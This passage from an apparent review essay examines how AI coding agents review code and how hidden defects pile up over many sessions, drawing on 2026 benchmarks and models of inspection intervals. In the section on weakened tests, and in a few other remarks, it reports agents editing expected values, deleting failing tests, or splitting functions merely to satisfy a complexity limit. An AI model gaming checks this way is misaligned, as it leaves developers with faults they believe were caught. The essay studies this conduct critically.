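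Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested this on 1,000 bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 public projects. Reviewers had caught half the bugs before the merge, and people had noticed the other half only afterwards. An AI reviewer received the pull request that introduced each bug, without being told that it contained a bug. The reviewer passed if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

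The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs at an average cost of about $3 per pull request. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers caught and 64.2% of the bugs that people noticed only after the merge. An AI reviewer could therefore have prevented many bugs that got past the projects' own checks.

But AI reviewers did worse in the conditions that matter most for long projects. They missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several file types. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines alone. On 800 tasks from two very large private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible this way (23% against 46%), performance fell by up to 25.5%. People were also relatively better at catching bugs that affected maintainability. An AI reviewer may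 therefore catch the wrong fee for two tools but miss the third copy of the fee calculation.

The models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%, so few of their failures came from looking in the wrong place. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only 8% of steps. Some also accepted what the author had written. In a pull request to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it.

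Yang and colleagues count only the bugs that a reviewer finds, so a reviewer loses no points for false alarms among its first five comments. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both missed bugs and false alarms. They used 90 patches that agents had written for the web framework Django. All had passed SWE-bench's tests, but 55 were wrong according to the researchers' corrected labels, which came mainly from stricter tests. Three Claude models reviewed each patch and could run the code and write their own tests.

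| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

The models rejected a correct patch in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. By the researchers' count, about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fails the stricter ones, so 100 of 600 such patches would be wrong. A reviewer that accepts 45% of wrong patches and rejects 9% of correct ones would let 45 wrong patches through and reject 45 correct ones. The share of wrong patches in the merged code would fall from 17% to 9%, an improvement worth the cost of well under a dollar per review. But 45 of the 100 rejections would be mistakes, and someone would have to identify them.

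The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so accepting them could be reasonable. All the patches came from one project. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose agent harness has a model review every change, though the results do little to promote it.

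Checking AI reviewers' comments can take up much of the time the reviewers save. Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported problems including too many comments, comments that were hard to verify, and mistakes from not knowing the project's unwritten rules. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found specific code suggestions in 57% of AI reviewers' comment threads on GitHub, compared with 21% of people's. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-generated reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved them no time.

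### Blind spots that models share

A second model adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, 9% get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 30% do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) hypothesizes that an agent and a reviewer from the same model family miss nearly the same faults, because they have similar training and the reviewer has only the code to go by. Without a separate specification, the reviewer can check whether the code is consistent but not whether it does what the user wanted.

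The available evidence is indirect. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that two reviewers using the same model shared 52.2% of their combined findings, so even a second review by the same model turns up new problems. The overlap can also help estimate how many faults both reviewers missed. The paper also cites an analysis of over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models had more correlated errors. A reviewing model from a different company may therefore be less independent than it seems.

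Yang and colleagues found little benefit from mixing models when an agent combined three separate reviews into one. Three reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.0% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 53.6% of those found later, compared with 65.6% and 49.0% for a single review. Three reviews by different models found 66.8% and 52.8%. Either set of three reviews cost more than three times as much as one review.

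However, that experiment used pull requests going back to 2015, long before coding agents, so it can't show whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. A direct test would have several models write code and then review their own faulty changes and one another's.

People and models seem to miss different things. Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs in their public set. That figure assumes people still catch every bug they used to catch before the merge. But at the company that doubled its output, about a third of pull requests no longer got any human review.

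## Tests, refactoring and scheduled clean-up: trials of ways to limit the damage

Developers have three main ways to limit hidden defects without reading all of an agent's code. Tests catch broken behaviour, such as the lost Sunday rule in the tool library's program. Structural checks automatically enforce rules about how the code is organised. A rule that only the database layer may query the database would have stopped the shortcut in the web shop's product catalogue. Refactoring makes later changes easier, for instance by merging the three late-fee calculations before the fee goes up. Researchers and companies reported on all three in 2026, but did not compare them on the same project.

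### A hundred rounds of changes to a web service

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many rounds of changes an agent can make to its own program before a test fails. The program is a REST API server, which stores records and answers requests sent over the web. In one scenario, it manages a coffee roaster's batches and subscriptions.

The benchmark holds a complete, structured description of what the server should do, including its record types, fields, allowed values and calculations. For each update, a language model (or a random generator, in some runs) picks a kind of change from a fixed list, such as adding a field or renaming a record type, and fills in the details. Ordinary code then checks that the change fits the description, updates the description and generates new tests from it. The researchers can therefore make a series of changes as long as their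 budget allows.

In the coffee roaster scenario, one round combined five changes, including adding a field for how customers want their beans ground and renaming the weight field. After the changes, tests send requests to the running server. One test tries to save a batch with an empty roast level, which the server must refuse. The tests cover everything in the current description, so they also detect regressions. In another scenario, an agent renamed the record type for climbing routes, but its server still answered requests at the old address with an empty list instead of an error.

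The agent gets written instructions with everything it needs to pass the tests, but it doesn't see the tests. Sobal and colleagues ran 26 combinations of seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and six harnesses. Each combination went through 20 scenarios, with an initial program and up to 100 rounds of changes. The longest-lasting programs grew to about 6,000 lines.

Without feedback, a run ended at the first failed test. The best combination, GLM-5 in a harness called Mini-SWE, passed an average of 6.2 stages, counting the initial program as one. Three of the seven models averaged less than one stage in every harness, so at least some of their runs failed on the initial program, before there was any earlier work to build on.

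The researchers then gave agents up to two more attempts at each stage, along with the error messages from the failed tests. All 26 combinations improved significantly. The results for GLM-5 in the OpenCode harness show how much the error messages contributed.

| Feedback after a failed test | Average stages passed (of 101) |
|---|---|
| None, the run ends | 4.5 |
| Two more attempts, told only that something failed | 10.7 |
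| Two more attempts, with detailed error messages | 57.0 |

The extra attempts alone roughly doubled the result, and the detailed messages multiplied it by another five. If the chance of passing were the same at every stage, the rise from 4.5 to 57 would mean that this chance increased from about 82% to 99%. A modest improvement in reliability at each stage therefore makes a large difference over a long series. Even at 99%, fewer than a third of runs would reach the end.

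The choice of harness also mattered. With detailed feedback, GLM-5 passed only 15.1 stages in Mini-SWE, although without feedback Mini-SWE had done slightly better than OpenCode. OpenHands was the worst harness for six of the seven models. Models did not reliably do better in their own makers' harnesses, and both Alibaba models did significantly worse in Alibaba's harness than in OpenCode.

Part of the gap arises because some harnesses break down less often, not because their agents write better code. OpenHands raises an error when an agent sends the same message four times in a row, and that error then blocks every later request. This ended 13 of GLM-5's 20 scenarios. Some agents also tried to restart their server with a command so broad that it shut down their own harness.

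Sobal and colleagues tested no closed models, because one set of 20 scenarios would have cost an estimated $13,600 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or $22,700 with GPT-5.5. Stronger models would probably last longer. A run ends at the first failure the agent can't repair, so the benchmark, unlike SWE-Milestone, doesn't measure how damage builds up afterwards. It also doesn't measure structure.

The experiment is good evidence that precise feedback helps agents repair the faults that tests detect. But the same tests were used for both feedback and scoring, so code with faults they missed still counted as a success. The tests also came from a complete description of the right behaviour, which few projects have. In ordinary projects, someone has to write the tests, and agents increasingly do this.

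### Tests that agents weaken or leave out of date

An agent whose change makes a test fail can correct the code or alter the test. Suppose a test checks that the tool library's program charges €1.50 for a drill that is three days late, and a faulty change makes the program charge €2.00. If the agent changes the amount in the test to €2.00, the test passes, and it will fail if someone later corrects the fee. But if the library raises its fee to one euro a day, changing the amount in the test to €3.00 is correct. Both edits replace one number with another, so judging whether an edit is right requires knowing what the library means to charge.

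*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports of agents editing expected values or deleting failing tests. The study compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed traces of an agent with 95,759 that did not, all from 391 Java projects. For changes of the same size within the same project, the agents' pull requests were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a new test, 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing test, and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one.

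Agents that routinely removed inconvenient tests would probably have produced the opposite pattern. The evidence on subtler damage is much weaker. Among the tests that agents modified, 0.79% lost all their assertions, compared with 0.49% in the other group. These losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may have been harmless because the assertions were moved into helper functions. The study also couldn't distinguish rewritten assertions that were stricter from those that were weaker, so it would have missed the change to €2.00. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data are inconclusive on whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. The study also covers only merged changes, so reviewers may have already rejected some of the worst cases.

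Leaving a test unchanged can also be a mistake. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. For example, if the tool library starts charging for each late tool separately, a test that returns a single tool will still pass. An agent that looks only for failures has no reason to add the second tool needed to check the new rule.

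Some tests check very little from the start. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five agents and found that 80.2% contained only weak explicit checks of the result, or none. A test with no check fails only if the program crashes. Milanese and colleagues found a much smaller problem, with only 6.4% of the new tests in agents' pull requests having no assertion of their own, compared with 10.6% in the other group.

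The two studies counted different things. Banik's figure includes weak checks and covers every changed test file, even those where the agent may have edited only supporting code. Milanese and colleagues looked at individual new tests and accepted any assertion, however weak. A project that judges an agent's testing by counting test files will therefore tend to overestimate how much protection the tests give.

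### Splitting a 17,155-line file

A developer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks had agents write an application of about 150,000 lines, hardly any of which the developer read. The code that reads and writes the database grew into a single file of 17,155 lines. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026) describes how the developer used this file to measure what refactoring saves.

First, a new agent added a small feature that records which users are watching which items. The developer noted how many tokens and how much time this took, then discarded the change. Claude then refactored the file one step at a time, and after each step another new agent made the same change. Each agent had no memory of the earlier attempts, so it could not get faster with practice as a person would.

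| Stage of the refactoring | Largest file (lines) | Input tokens for the same change | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 17,155 | 159,564 | 342 |
| After removing repeated code (step 6) | 16,469 | 171,251 | 1,353 |
| After moving some code to other files (step 11) | 11,122 | 133,016 | 600 |
| Before the last split (step 14) | 7,225 | 107,205 | 523 |
| After the last split (step 15) | 3,695 | 27,360 | 454 |

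Input tokens fell by 83%. The database code shrank only slightly, from 17,155 to 16,608 lines, but it was now spread over 19 files, and the agent could skip most of them. Removing repeated code saved no input tokens by itself, but it prepared for the later splits. The last step accounted for 60% of the saving.

The change took the least time on the first attempt, before any refactoring. The developer found that a very large cache of build files had been slowing down the tests, so the times are a poor measure of the code's structure.

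At the prices of the time, the saving came to about 40 cents per change. The developer forgot to count the tokens that the refactoring used but estimates at most five million. If it used five million, it would take about 38 similar changes to save that many tokens. Recovering the money could take more changes, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

The experiment held the model, instruction and task constant, but it covered one application, one small change and apparently one attempt per measurement. Three pairs of neighbouring steps have identical figures, so each pair probably shares a measurement. The developer recorded tokens, time and lines of code but not whether the added feature worked.

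The token counts are also rough, because the agents reported how many characters they had read and the developer divided by four. The first figure works out to 37 characters per line of the huge file, about what one would expect if the agent counted the whole file. If it had read only parts of the file, the real saving was smaller.

The 7% to 8% saving that Trivedi and Schmitt found across 33 tasks is a better guide to typical projects. The Thoughtworks result suggests that the saving can be much larger when a single file has become unmanageable.

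The application's normal development process already included a refactoring step, but this had not stopped the file from growing. When asked directly to refactor, Claude needed detailed guidance from the developer to find the right changes, and it skipped the most valuable split on the first pass. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) reports a similar result for public Java projects, where agents explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1% of their commits but had little effect on design problems.

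### Faults that refactoring adds

Agents sometimes break a program while tidying it. In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor 24,620 short programs from programming contests, each one twice. In one run, the agent had only a general instruction to improve maintainability. In the other, it could also use a tool that lists structural problems and calculates the program's CodeHealth score. The researchers then ran tests the agent had not seen.

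| Language | Still passes all tests, general instruction | Still passes, with the tool | Passes and has a higher score, general instruction | Passes and has a higher score, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 62.1% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 42.8% |
| Java | 77.2% | 68.6% | 33.6% | 54.8% |
| Python | 82.4% | 78.7% | 34.4% | 60.3% |

With only the general instruction, the agent mostly made cosmetic changes. Renaming variables accounted for 41% of its detected edits in Java and 57% in Python. With the tool, it split large functions into smaller ones much more often. This improved the score in far more programs but also made the agent more likely to break them, particularly in Java. In C++, crashes in the connection to the tool probably explain the whole drop.

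The tool's benefit depended on the code's condition. For programs that started with a score below about 4.9 in C++, 5.9 in Java or 7.1 in Python, the agent was less likely to produce a working improvement with the tool than without it. These estimates are rough because few programs scored that low (ten of the Python programs were below 6), but they suggest that the code that most needs restructuring is also the easiest to break.

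Some of the successful refactorings created new structural problems. When the agent split a Java function, it often passed long lists of values between the pieces, and the number of places with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825. The agent used three to five times as many tokens with the tool as without it. The same score guided the agent and measured its success, so the improvement in the table doesn't prove that the programs became easier to change. One of the three researchers works for CodeScene, which sells the tool.

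These failure rates are higher than current agents with proper tests would produce. Hagatulah and colleagues used a small open-weight model, gave it no access to the tests and did not tell it to check its work. The Python programs come from the earlier study by Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, in which Claude Code broke only about 5% of the programs it refactored. But even a 5% rate would be serious in a system that makes many small clean-up changes every week and has no tests to catch the faults.

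### How OpenAI replaced its Friday clean-up

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product for which the company's Codex agents wrote all the code. The project began in late August 2025 with an empty repository and three engineers. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, including tests, documentation and internal tools. The team had grown to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of employees had used the product.

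OpenAI is reporting on its own product, built with a tool it sells. It estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but it had no comparison project to test that estimate.

The agents copied patterns already in the code, including bad ones, much as an agent in SWE-Maintain had repeated its own faulty line-splitting. At first, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They could not keep up with the agents, so they moved the clean-up into the harness.

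The first part of the new system is a set of written rules that the team calls "golden principles". One requires agents to use shared helper functions instead of writing their own. The three late-fee calculations broke this rule. Another forbids guessing how incoming data is structured. The rules are kept in the repository with design documents, plans and a list of known technical debt, because an agent can't see what engineers have agreed in a chat. The team first tried one long instruction file, but it took up too much of the context window and went out of date. Now a file of about 100 lines directs agents to the relevant documents, and a separate agent regularly looks for outdated ones.

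Automatic checks enforce many of the rules. Each business area of the product has a fixed series of layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Linters, programs that check code against such rules, report any violation in an error message that includes instructions for fixing it. They also limit file size. Such a limit would have flagged the Thoughtworks file long before it reached 17,155 lines.

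Other agents regularly check for deviations from the rules, update quality grades for each area and open small refactoring pull requests. According to Lopopolo, most of these can be reviewed by a person in under a minute and then merged automatically. At Thoughtworks, by contrast, the agent had a general refactoring step but no specific rule that the huge file violated.

A structural check finds only violations of rules that somebody has thought of. Agents can also satisfy a rule without improving the code, as they did in the experiment by Chapados and colleagues when they split functions to get below a complexity limit. At OpenAI, agents also write the linters and continuous integration settings, so an agent could loosen a rule just as it could weaken a test. Lopopolo does not report whether this has happened.

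The team also lets few checks block a merge. When a test fails only some of the time, the agents often rerun it instead of stopping. Lopopolo argues that with agents, fixing a mistake takes little effort, while waiting wastes a lot of time. In the compiler project, Carlini instead added stricter integration tests once regressions became frequent. Rerunning a test can save time if the test itself is unreliable, but it can also hide a real fault that appears only occasionally, such as the rare timing error in the example from *Beyond the 'Diff'*.

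Lopopolo gives no figures for defects, regressions or code structure before and after the change, so the account doesn't show how much drift the system prevents. It does show that a team can replace weekly manual clean-up with rules and agents and still release a working product. The team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on OpenAI's account published on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, argues that a harness can capture only part of what experienced developers contribute. It recommends using the harness to direct people's attention to where it matters most, not to remove them from the process.

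### Combining the remedies

Refactoring is much safer with good tests. In the experiment by Hagatulah and colleagues, many of the faults would have shown up if the agent had compiled and run its own code. A harness could also protect the tests themselves during a pure refactoring, which should not change the program's behaviour. It could reject any clean-up that changes an expected result, without working out which value is right, but still let a test call a function by a new name. This rule would not work for new features, which often change expected results for good reasons.

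Structural rules can stop a known fault from spreading. Ordinary tests would probably miss the web request without a time limit that Devin added to a search tool, because the other server normally answers. Somebody has to notice the first such request, but a linter rule can then find all the others and block new ones. OpenAI's team similarly turns review comments and users' bug reports into documentation or automatic checks.

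## What the cases share, where they differ, and how often to inspect a project

In nearly every experiment and project, agents finished their work but left faults that were found only through further checks, such as hidden tests, random programs or a person reading the code. The cases differ in the code agents started from, the number of steps and the kinds of defect the researchers could detect.

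| Case | Who wrote the starting code | Steps | What was measured | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlopCodeBench | The agent itself | 3 to 8 | Hidden tests, complexity, wasteful and duplicated lines | Broken features, overgrown functions, repeated code | Poor design that fits no formula or rule |
| SWE-Milestone | People, then the agent | 9 to 23 | Tests fixed and broken | Regressions in well-tested behaviour | Structural defects, faults in untested behaviour |
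| SWE-Maintain | People or the agent, compared | 3 | Tests of new and earlier tasks, tokens | Inherited failures and their effect on the next task | Structural harm that builds up over many changes |
| CodeThread | People or the agent, compared | 2 | Tests of the second step | Altered behaviour that trips up the next agent | Effects on any later task |
| Clean and messy versions of the same projects | People and agents, restructured by agents | 1 | Hidden tests, tokens | Extra effort caused by messy code | Effects over many tasks |
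| StaminaBench | The agent itself | Up to 100 | Tests after every round | The first fault the agent can't repair | Later faults, structural defects |
| Claude's C compiler | Agents | Nearly 2,000 sessions | Test suites, random programs, expert reviews | Wrong results, weaknesses in the design | How quickly defects accumulated |
| Cursor's browser | Agents | About a week of work | Builds, screenshots, structural ratings | Visible errors, poor structure | Faults that need long or unusual use |
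| Public repositories | People and agents | Months of commits | Rewritten lines, reverts, bug fixes, warnings | Faults that somebody or some tool noticed | Faults that nobody has found |

### Why structure and behaviour give different results

Code structure clearly got worse on SlopCodeBench, and complexity rose and stayed higher in the projects that adopted Cursor. Yet in SWE-Maintain and CodeThread, neither the size nor the complexity of an agent's code predicted when that code would make the next agent fail. The number of steps probably explains much of the difference, because duplicated code, unlike a broken feature that fails its test immediately, does no harm until somebody has to change it, and that may never happen in two or three short tasks.

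The experiments that compare agents' code directly with people's stop after two or three steps, and most of the longer cases have no matching runs on human-written code. SWE-Milestone has both long series and runs on human-written code, but its scores depend only on tests. None of the cases shows whether the structure that agents build up over 40 sessions makes session 41 harder than it would be in a comparable program written by people.

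The researchers also counted the two kinds of defect differently. In SWE-Maintain, an inherited failure counts against every later task until an agent repairs it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the large gap on broken code therefore comes from how they defined their strict measure. A structural defect affects the result only if it makes an agent fail. If the agent reads more files but still succeeds, the harm appears in the token count, where Trivedi and Schmitt found it.

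Agents tend to follow the structure of the code they find, so an agent can do little structural damage to an established project but build a tangled program when it starts from scratch.

### A simple model of accumulation

A small model shows how much the repair of old defects matters over a long project. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose each session adds k hidden defects on average and repairs each old one with probability r. After three sessions, the expected stock of defects is k + k(1 − r) + k(1 − r)², because some of the earlier ones have gone. Adding up the same series for n sessions gives

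stock = (k ÷ r) × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

With k = 0.5, or one new defect every two sessions, the stock grows as follows.

| Chance of repair per session (r) | After 3 sessions | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 16 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If agents add k hidden defects per session, and each defect has a probability r of being removed in a session, the number of defects approaches k ÷ r. A defect survives for 1 ÷ r sessions on average, which is 50 sessions when r is 0.02 and five when r is 0.2. Two teams whose agents make mistakes at the same rate can therefore end up with a tenfold difference in hidden defects.

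After three sessions, the three rows are almost the same. An experiment that short could measure k but would give very little information about r, even though r largely determines the state of the program after 50 sessions.

None of the cases in the table measures r directly, and the 1.9% full-repair rate from SWE-Maintain can't substitute for it, because the agents couldn't see the failing tests. Pan and colleagues call for longer series that record how long a failure lasts and whether later agents repair it. Deng and colleagues come closest to measuring r, because they followed each broken test until it passed again. Dividing the number of tests repaired at a milestone by the number already failing when the milestone began would give a rough repair rate, though for tests rather than faults.

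### How often to inspect

A team can also remove defects through regular inspections. An inspection here means examining the whole program, not just the latest change, and repairing whatever turns up. Suppose the team inspects every m sessions and finds a share d of the defects present, and that nobody repairs anything in between. With k = 0.5, m = 10 and d = 0.8, the program has five defects before the first inspection and one after it. The next ten sessions bring the stock to six, and later peaks settle at 6.25. In general,

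peak = k × m ÷ d

Inspecting every five sessions halves the peak to about 3.1, as would halving the number of new defects. Superficial inspections that find only 40% of defects would double the peak, so two of them in ten sessions keep it no lower than one thorough inspection does.

Inspecting early also makes each repair easier. Suppose an agent writes a function for the tool library that counts how many days late a tool is, and the function always returns one day too many. In that session, the repair is a single line. Ten sessions later, the fee page and the monthly statement each subtract a day to get the right amount, and a test expects the wrong number. Anyone who corrects the function now has to change the test and also find and remove both subtractions, which would otherwise undercharge members by a day. If the program has stored wrong day counts in its database, those need correcting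 too.

Pan and colleagues give the same reason for running all earlier tests before a task ends, while the repair is "still local". But nobody in these cases measured how the effort of repairing a given fault grows with its age.

If a team can guess that growth, it can work out a sensible interval. Suppose an inspection takes F hours, and each defect takes c hours longer to repair for every session it remains in the code. The average stock between inspections is km(1/d − ½), so the cost per session that depends on the interval is

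F ÷ m + c × k × m × (1/d − ½)

The first part falls as inspections become rarer, and the second part rises. Their sum is lowest at

m = √(F ÷ (c × k × (1/d − ½)))

If an inspection takes four hours, each defect adds six minutes to every session (c = 0.1), k = 0.5 and d = 0.8, the best interval is about ten sessions. If each defect adds 24 minutes instead, the best interval drops to about five. A rough guess is good enough, because with the original figures, inspecting every five or every 20 sessions takes only about a quarter more time overall than inspecting every ten.

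The calculation leaves out the harm that defects do to users. For a program that handles payments or medical records, that harm could easily outweigh the repair costs and justify inspecting much more often. The calculation also treats F as fixed, although a bigger program takes longer to inspect.

Waiting may also lower the share of defects that an inspection finds. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files containing different numbers of security flaws. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when there was one per file, 55% when there were three and 39% when there were nine. The models tended to stop after reporting a few problems. If d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the peak in the example rises from 6.25 to 12.5. The models tested were older open ones, and a project's defects are usually spread over many files. Still, a team that uses AI reviewers should repeat the review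 after each round of repairs until it finds nothing new.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

To choose an interval, a team needs some idea of k and d, but an inspection reveals only the faults that someone finds. To deal with this, researchers have borrowed a method from biology called capture–recapture. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software researchers began applying the method to inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

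Two reviewers take the place of the two catches. They examine the same code separately, and then

estimated total = faults found by A × faults found by B ÷ faults found by both

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 faults, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of the faults are on both lists. B found half of the faults that A found. If B is equally good at finding the faults that A missed, B's 10 faults are about half of the total, so the total is about 20. Together the reviewers found 16 different faults, so there are about 4 that neither has found.

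The team can also use the result to make its first estimates of d and k in the inspection model. Finding 16 of 20 faults means d is 0.8. If the agents had worked for 40 sessions without an inspection and repaired nothing themselves, k would be 0.5.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very imprecise. If the reviewers had found five faults in common instead of six, it would be 24, with seven unseen; if they had found seven, it would be about 17, with two unseen. With no faults in common, the formula gives no answer. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) uses a common correction that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives 19.4 for the original example and still works when the reviewers have no faults in common.

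In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, Briand, El Emam and Freimut tested several versions of the method on NASA documents describing software for supporting satellites. They knew from later stages of development which defects the documents contained. They grouped professional reviewers into teams of two to six and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects. The best versions were generally fairly accurate but occasionally far too high or too low, and a team has no easy way to recognise a bad estimate. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version is accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers.

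### Reviewers with the same blind spots

The simple formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. Suppose the program in the example really has 30 faults, but 10 of them are visible only to someone who compares distant parts of the code, which neither reviewer does. The reviewers still find 12 and 10 faults, with six in common, so they estimate a total of 20 and think four remain when 14 do.

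Faults that are merely hard to find have a similar effect. Both reviewers find the easy ones, so their lists overlap a lot and the search looks more complete than it was. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) found that the method underestimated the remaining faults because real inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. Briand and colleagues recommend versions of the method that account for some faults being harder to find than others, but even those can't count faults that no reviewer could have found.

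Using two runs of the same model is particularly risky. The findings of two such reviewers in *When Does a Second Model Help?* overlapped by 52.2%. If each reported the same number of faults and all were real, the formula would imply that together they had found about 90% of the total. Results from Yang and colleagues give reason to doubt such a figure. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of one set of bugs. Three independent reviews at that rate would have found 96%, but three combined found only 68.0%. Some findings may have been lost when an agent merged the reviews, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model mostly missed the same bugs each time.

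Blind spots also make the inspection schedule less effective. In the example with 30 faults, 10 invisible ones appeared in 40 sessions, or one every four sessions. Inspecting every ten sessions would keep the visible faults at or below 6.25, but the invisible ones would keep accumulating even if the same reviewers inspected more often.

Using different kinds of reviewer should help. *PROBE* (2026) reports that coding agents find different bugs than maintainers fix, so a person and an agent may cover more of the program together than two agents would. But using different kinds of reviewer can also make the formula's estimate too high. If one reviewer looks mainly for wrong calculations and another for duplicated code, they will share few findings even if they have found nearly everything. False alarms also raise the estimate, because each one lengthens a reviewer's list and usually appears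 on only one list.

A more direct check is to put known faults into a copy of the program and count how many the reviewers find. A team could reuse faults that agents introduced earlier and someone has since fixed. This measures d without assuming that reviewers are independent, but only for faults like those the team already knows.

### When the rates are not constant

The accumulation model also assumes that k and r stay the same throughout a project. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar assumption for single tasks, that an agent has a constant hazard rate. This means it has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, however much it has already done. Like METR, Ord counts the minutes a person would need. Success rates then fall exponentially with task length. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that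 completes a one-day task half the time would complete a two-day task a quarter of the time. This is what one would expect if a long task consists of many small ones and the agent has to succeed at all of them.

The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, but Ord later accepted a new analysis, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in which the hazard falls as an agent gets further into a task. Under the typical estimate for agents, an agent that completes half of its one-day tasks would complete about 35% of two-day tasks, instead of the 25% that a constant hazard predicts. If the same held for hidden defects, k would fall over the course of a project.

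However, a falling hazard across many tasks doesn't show that the hazard falls within any one of them. Suppose an agent starts 100 tasks, half of them easy, with a 10% chance of failure per hour, and half hard, with a 50% chance. It fails at 30% of the tasks in the first hour, 24% of the remaining ones in the second and 19% in the third. Each task's hazard is constant, but the average falls because the hard tasks tend to fail sooner, leaving a larger share of easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that even a perfectly measured curve of success against task length can't rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

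The same kind of mixture makes a model with a constant r underestimate the stock of defects. Suppose half of the new defects have a 20% chance of repair in each session and the other half, perhaps structural ones, have a 2% chance. The average for new defects is 11%, and a model with r = 0.11 predicts a stock of 4.5 after 50 sessions. With the two separate rates, the expected stock is 9.2, because agents soon repair most of the easy defects while the hard ones accumulate.

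Zhao also tested whether the same steps become harder inside a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to carry out a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. It got every step of a 24-step task right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573. A follow-up experiment showed that most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, not from the request for more steps. If coding agents react in a similar way, k could rise because a growing program gives them more to read, even if all the earlier code is correct. However, arithmetic with small models is weak evidence for this.

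Errors can also cause further errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as the words came up one by one. They then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers a conversation contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though each turn required the same simple addition. They call this self-conditioning. Very large models were almost perfect when the earlier answers were all correct, but they still got worse when some were wrong.

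Models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier conversation reduced it in the other models. Both findings are encouraging for coding agents, since current ones reason at length and a new session starts with an empty conversation. But the faulty code is still there, and agents copy its patterns into new code. In SWE-Maintain, for example, an agent copied its own line-splitting mistake. The running-total experiment can't show how common this is.

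The accumulation model can include such an effect. Suppose each existing defect leads to 0.05 new ones per session, in addition to the usual k = 0.5. With r = 0.2, the stock still levels off, at 3.3 instead of 2.5. With r = 0.02, each defect creates new ones faster than agents repair it, so the stock grows without limit. It reaches 56 after 50 sessions, compared with 16 without the effect.

A team could look for this pattern in its inspection records. If the number of new faults per session keeps rising while the tasks and inspections stay about the same, the constant-rate model is too optimistic, and the team should inspect more often or stop adding features until it repairs the old faults.
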